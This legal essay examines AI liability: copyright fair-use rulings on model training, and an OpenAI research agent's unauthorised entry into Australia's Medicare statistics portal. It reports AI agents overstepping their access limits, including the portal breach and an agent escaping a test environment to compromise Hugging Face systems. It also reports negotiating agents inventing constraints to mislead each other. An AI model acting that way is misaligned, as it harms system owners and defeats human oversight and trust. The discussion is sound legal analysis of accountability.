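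Ayres and Balkin's parallel with the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act is imperfect. That securities bill would have removed a state-of-mind requirement and, in exchange, offered a defence for those who took reasonable steps. Copyright infringement has no such requirement to remove, so only the defence would be new. Congress never passed the bill (S. 3554 in the Senate), and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

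A safe harbor also changes companies' behaviour only if they fear being held liable without it. Sotomayor made this point about the 1998 act, which protects internet providers that cut off repeat infringers. Once *Cox* had removed most of the liability, she wrote, providers had little reason to seek the protection. Similarly, an AI company that expects to win on ordinary fair use would not install expensive filters to qualify for a second defence. The proposal therefore works better if the steps are compulsory for anyone who claims fair use.

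### Filters, pirated books and competition in court

Alsup's ruling of 23 June 2025 comes close to the proposal on filters. He held that training Claude on books was fair use, and he relied repeatedly on the fact that the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached users. Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent this. But Alsup relied on the result rather than Anthropic's effort, writing that if infringing passages had reached users, the authors "would have a different case". The safe harbor would protect a company that had acted reasonably even if such passages did reach users.

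Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the AI company. Meta had taken measures to stop its Llama models from reciting their training data, and even an expert trying to extract text could get no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

The two judges disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of the books for training. He doubted that a later fair use could ever justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that one could have bought. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training they were for, and held that they were fair use on the evidence before him. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

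Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the library, about $3,000 per book. A new judge gave final approval in July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, as Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports. At $150,000 a book, damages could in theory have exceeded $72 billion. Yet none of Ayres and Balkin's examples of reasonable steps concerns where the company gets its books. They do call for care in choosing training material when they discuss defamation, and a safe harbor for copyright would need a similar requirement.

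The judges also disagreed about competition. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* said that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed this was true but compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well, which is not a harm copyright prevents. Chhabria rejected that comparison because a schoolchild cannot produce competing books in the quantities a model can. He thought such market dilution would often make unlicensed training unlawful, but the plaintiffs in his case had offered almost no evidence of it. Both judges refused to count the loss of fees for training licences, since an owner is entitled to those fees only if training requires a licence.

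The US Copyright Office took a position closer to Chhabria's in a pre-publication report released in May 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office said that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. It accepted that dilution can count as market harm. It also thought that effective limits on output help a company's case and that knowingly using pirated works hurts it, but that neither is decisive. Filters are therefore one consideration among several, and carry less weight than they would under Ayres and Balkin's safe harbor.

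The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first appellate ruling on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a competing search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the legal database Westlaw. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), which criticises the decision, the court held that the headnotes are copyrightable and upheld the ruling against Ross. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, gives the number of protected headnotes as 2,243 and stresses that the court considered the trained system's purpose.

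Ross is a difficult case for a safe harbor based on filters. Ross's tool answered legal questions by finding court opinions, so a filter that blocked copied headnotes would have had little to block. Ross still lost, because it had used Westlaw's material to build a competing product. The ruling's reach is uncertain. The tool did not generate text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say so. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the other suits. The ruling also does not bind the California court that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) still described the law as unsettled in early November.

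With so few rulings, it is easy to read too much into them. Whether the tool generates text, whether it competes directly with the owner, and how creative the originals were would each explain the results. Ayres and Listokin later discussed this kind of mistake in *Legal Overfitting* (2026), borrowing a concept from machine learning. A model overfits if it treats accidents in past data as causes and then predicts new cases badly. They illustrate the problem with a decision tree, a series of branching questions, fitted to fair use decisions. A tree with enough branches can account for every past case, so it should be judged by how well it predicts cases that were not used to build it.

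The article gives some indirect support to Ayres and Balkin's preference for a rule over case-by-case judgments, because a company can check whether it has a filter more easily than it can predict how a court will weigh the four fair use factors. But the article is about how judges and lawyers should learn from precedent, and it does not establish whether training is fair use or which steps a safe harbor should require.

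### Paying the authors

Output filters don't help an author who objects to the training itself. Suppose a company trains a model on all 40 of a novelist's romances, and users generate thousands of new ones with it. These copy none of her sentences, characters or plots, so they all pass the filter. The company has met all the safe harbor's requirements, but her sales fall and she receives nothing for the use of her books or for the competition.

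This is a problem by Ayres and Balkin's own standard. They write that mass infringement matters to the extent that it weakens people's incentive to create new work, and large numbers of lawful imitations can weaken that incentive just as much. Their general principle that AI companies should bear the costs they impose on others also seems to support paying her, although the law does not normally make a business compensate the rivals it outcompetes.

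Ayres and Balkin partly answer this by saying that governments may need to find ways other than copyright to support human creators, but they leave that subject for another essay. Public grants or a levy on AI companies could provide this support, and might reach authors whom no licensing organisation could find. But if Congress adopted the safe harbor first, AI companies would already have their protection and little reason to support a levy. Congress could avoid this by making payment into a fund for authors one of the conditions of the safe harbor. Such a payment would also fit the idea of granting fair use in return for something better than filters alone would.

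## An AI agent that enters a system without permission: the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use for aggregated figures, and retrieved public and non-public data.

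OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept access.

OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing past runs of its agents. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

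Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations or failing to report incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one to consider changing the criminal law. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

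### Why a prosecution would be difficult

Laws against breaking into computers commonly require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code contains a similar offence for restricted data. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to cause the access, which could be difficult if an AI model acted on its own or outside its parameters.

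If an OpenAI employee had broken into the portal, a prosecutor could have looked for messages showing that she knew she was not allowed in. Because an agent broke in instead, there may be no person who knew that the access was unauthorised. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says that an AI agent cannot hold intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of whoever deployed it. He does not say whether OpenAI committed an offence.

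Australian law offers one way around this. A court can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, even if no senior manager ordered it. But the Criminal Code attributes an act to a company only when an employee, agent or officer commits it, and it is doubtful that a program counts as any of these. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that the employees who ran the AI agent caused the unauthorised access, and then show that OpenAI's culture tolerated such access. Carelessness about what AI agents might do might not be enough.

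Ayres and Balkin describe this kind of gap, in which a company replaces a person with a program and the required state of mind disappears. Their essay came out nineteen months before the breach, and they did not apply it to computer break-ins, so using their three routes in this case extends their argument.

### Applying the three routes

The first route makes a person or company responsible for what a program does on its behalf. The principal is unusually easy to identify here, because OpenAI developed the agent, deployed it and gave it its task. The agent was also looking for health data when it broke in, which is close to that task. If a human researcher had done the same, her employer could hardly argue that she was acting for her own purposes.

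Under the second route, a court would examine OpenAI's own care. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that a company could prevent such hacks simply by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That would also have prevented most of the research. A court applying the risk-utility test would consider precautions that interfered less with the research, such as limiting the agent to approved sources or using software to stop it when it tried to get around a restriction. A monitor that stopped the agent after its failed attempt at the first institute would have prevented the Medicare breach, whatever method the agent went on to use.

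The third route, the duty of someone who hosts a program for others, doesn't fit, since OpenAI was running the agent itself.

Even so, a civil claim on either of the first two routes might achieve little. Negligence compensates for harm, and on OpenAI's account the harm was small. Services Australia could claim the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but courts are often reluctant to award purely financial losses in negligence. Australia's new civil claim for serious invasions of privacy would not help much either, because there is no evidence that the agent saw anyone's personal information. Computer-access offences exist partly because entering a system can be wrong even if the intruder damages nothing, and an objective standard for compensation does not address that wrong.

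Ayres and Balkin's main rule could fill this gap if it applied to the offence itself. A court would then ask whether OpenAI had acted unreasonably, and would not need to find that anyone intended the access. But an engineer who configured a test badly could go to prison for hacking.

The Australian review suggested a separate offence instead. A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says no other country has legislated on those terms. Since 2011, Britain has similarly made companies liable for bribes paid on their behalf unless they had adequate procedures to prevent them.

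This is close to Ayres and Balkin's proposal, and easier to defend as criminal law. A court would judge a company by an objective standard, without having to call anyone a hacker. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". But the suggested wording covers companies that develop models, and might miss one that carelessly deploys somebody else's model. A court would also have to decide whether reading internal file names is harmful conduct. And a new offence would be unlikely to apply to a breach that happened before Parliament created it.

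People at OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before they told Services Australia. A law with a fixed deadline for reporting breaches could penalise that delay without any theory of what the agent intended.

### When several companies are involved

Most AI agents will involve different companies in different roles. Suppose a hospital analyst asks an AI research assistant for spending figures, and the assistant then breaks into the Medicare portal. A software firm sells the assistant and decides which websites it can reach, and another company trained the model it runs on.

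The analyst, or the hospital she works for, looks most like the principal, because the assistant was carrying out her request. But she may have had no way to see what it was doing or stop it. Agency law would then hold liable the party least able to prevent the break-in. The software firm could have restricted access, and the developer could have trained the model to stop when a website denied it access.

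Gervais and Nay divide responsibility in much the same way. Developers shape a system's behaviour through its design, training data and objectives, while deployers choose its setting, safeguards and users. Those who build it into a workflow and those who rely on its output also bear some responsibility. This division is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much each party should pay. A court could hold the developer and the software firm jointly liable and let them argue about their shares, as it might with two careless drivers who injure a passenger. The analyst would probably owe nothing unless she had asked for restricted data or ignored a warning. A standard of reasonable care works better here than a search for one principal, since more than one company can be careless.

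### Foreseeing a break-in

A negligence claim also requires foreseeable harm. OpenAI could argue that nobody predicted that an agent asked about medical spending would enter this portal by this method. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects that defence, so the test is whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent entering a system without permission.

The harm can also be described too generally. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), making AI agents reliably act as their principals intend is an unsolved technical problem. A developer therefore knows that any agent might do something nobody wanted. If that knowledge were enough to make a harm foreseeable, every harm would be foreseeable, and releasing any agent might count as negligent. The Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* rejected much the same argument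 about a chatbot's mistakes.

Developers train agents to keep working when their first approach fails. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age that it was a bit disingenuous to call the agent "misaligned", because these models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". An access restriction is one such obstacle, so it is easy to foresee that an agent with internet access, a research goal and weak safeguards might try to get past one.

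It is less certain how clear this was to OpenAI on 19 June, because the best-known incidents came afterwards. According to Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July that an agent had escaped a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three similar incidents on 30 July. These reports cannot show what OpenAI knew in June, though its earlier test records might. But after these reports, a company would find it very hard to argue that the next such breach was unforeseeable.

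California has barred a related defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the system autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the law does not impose strict liability. It supports Ayres and Balkin's view that people who choose to use software should not escape responsibility by blaming it, but the victim must still find a legal claim and prove it. The statute also does not supply the intent that a criminal offence requires.

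### Whether AI agents should have duties of their own

Ayres and Balkin address all their rules to humans. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), want the law to impose duties on AI agents as well, and to require that agents in high-stakes settings be designed to obey them. An agent would then be loyal to its principal only within the law. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can match human experts at any computer task.

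Legal duties currently apply to persons, so such an agent has none to obey. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, quotes an earlier article with Ramakrishnan in which they wrote that telling AIs to follow the law is a bit like saying "cows should follow the law". They propose giving AI agents duties without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "legal actorship" and treats it as the proposal's central innovation.

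O'Keefe and colleagues see their proposal as a complement to holding principals liable, most useful where liability is weak. Their leading example is government, since legal immunities often protect officials and the state from claims for damages. If a ministry's AI agent breaks into a journalist's computer, a rule that the ministry must pay for unreasonable conduct may not help the journalist. An agent that refuses to break in would protect the journalist much better.

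In the Medicare case, a duty on the agent would give OpenAI's engineers the clear goal of building an agent that stops when it lacks permission. But if the agent broke the rule, OpenAI would have to pay any fine. The duty is mainly a design requirement, which a legislature could impose on developers directly.

It also brings back the question of intention. If an AI agent is to obey a law against intentionally entering a system without authorisation, someone must be able to tell when it has done so. One answer is to define an intention as a functional disposition, meaning a stable tendency to choose actions because they lead to a certain result. An agent could have such a disposition without feelings or consciousness, and its logs and its behaviour in repeated tests could be evidence of it. On this view, the claim that AI programs have no intentions is too hasty.

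Judging reasonableness can also involve states of mind, because what counts as reasonable often depends on what the actor knew. A courier who enters an unlocked office may be acting reasonably if he thinks it is the reception, but not if he has just read a sign telling him to keep out. To judge an agent's conduct in the same way, a court would need to know what information the agent had about whether it was allowed to enter. The court could avoid that question by judging only the company's care, but the company might then owe less than if it had employed a person.

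### The argument from experiments

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds, so responsibility must always trace back to a human. They think this view underestimates how far the law already departs from what people actually had in mind, since courts infer intent from conduct and convict companies, which have no minds. They think the useful question is when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

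They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server that checked its users' identity. Over 50 trials, the researchers introduced four kinds of failure in varying order and severity: missing software, denied file permissions, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent rarely just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, and sometimes switched to another programming language. It did not always finish, but it never moved to a different goal. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure were active than in the mildest trials, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to start again with a new approach.

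In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep costs low and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to mislead each other.

The results make it harder to dismiss such behaviour as random, but they are weaker evidence about intention. An agent that keeps to the goal in its instructions may only be good at following instructions, and Gervais and Nay did not compare the agents with people or simpler software. They do not name the model they tested. They acknowledge that the settings were controlled, that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, and that the AI program Claude Code designed, ran and initially evaluated the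 experiments with little human direction. Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.

Neither experiment tests whether the agent had registered that it lacked permission, which would matter most in a computer-access case. Persistence may show that an agent was trying to get data, but the offence also depends on knowing that access wasn't permitted. A better experiment would vary whether a website clearly prohibited access and test whether the agent behaved differently.

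Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. The Medicare agent scores highly on the first two, because it found the portal without anyone naming it and carried on after failing elsewhere. Reliance has no bearing on the case. OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened, so opacity is a weaker reason than usual for easing the burden of proof. How the setting should count is debatable, because the agent was working on health data but in an internal run with no patients using it.

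Only autonomy and persistence are evidence of anything like an intention. Opacity and use in a hospital rather than a shop are reasons to make liability easier to prove, but they don't make an agent more purposeful. Ayres and Balkin also want to make liability easier to prove, and their approach would take fewer steps.

The charge of metaphysical denial is therefore only partly fair. Ayres and Balkin claim only that current programs lack human-like intentions, and they ascribe intentions to programs anyway through their presumption about foreseeable consequences. Gervais and Nay acknowledge this technique in a footnote. They also agree with Ayres and Balkin that AI systems should not become legal persons and that humans should pay. In the Medicare case, both approaches place responsibility on OpenAI.

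The two approaches do differ over evidence. Ayres and Balkin would apply their presumption to any program, whether it persisted through ten obstacles or made one simple error. Gervais and Nay would look at what the system did, and could reach different answers in a contract case and a criminal one. This disagreement matters if a finding of intent has consequences beyond ordinary compensation.

### Where intention still matters

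Punishment is the clearest case, because a company may fairly be fined for failing to take reasonable steps, but prison usually requires that a person knew or intended something. Gervais and Nay reject finding an AI system itself guilty, since it cannot be meaningfully blamed or punished. An intention ascribed to a program should not be enough to convict its developer either, because the developer may never have shared that intention.

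Punitive damages raise a similar problem. Courts award them for malice or conscious disregard for others, not for ordinary negligence. If a court presumed that a program intended every foreseeable result and attributed that intention to the company, the company could owe punitive damages for a mistake that would be only negligence if an employee had made it. Ayres and Balkin do not say whether their presumption should apply to punitive damages. Limiting it to compensatory damages would be safer.

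Recklessness is about the people who deploy a system. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal statutes, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of AI agents' persistence grows, companies that release them into high-risk settings will find it harder to claim they didn't know of the danger. A company that deliberately avoids testing might count as having known what the tests would have shown.

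This part of their argument doesn't depend on AI systems having intentions. After the incidents of summer 2026, a manager who gives a similar agent open internet access and turns off its safeguards may be reckless in the ordinary sense. A prosecutor would look for incident reports the manager had read, warnings from her engineers and her reasons for going ahead.
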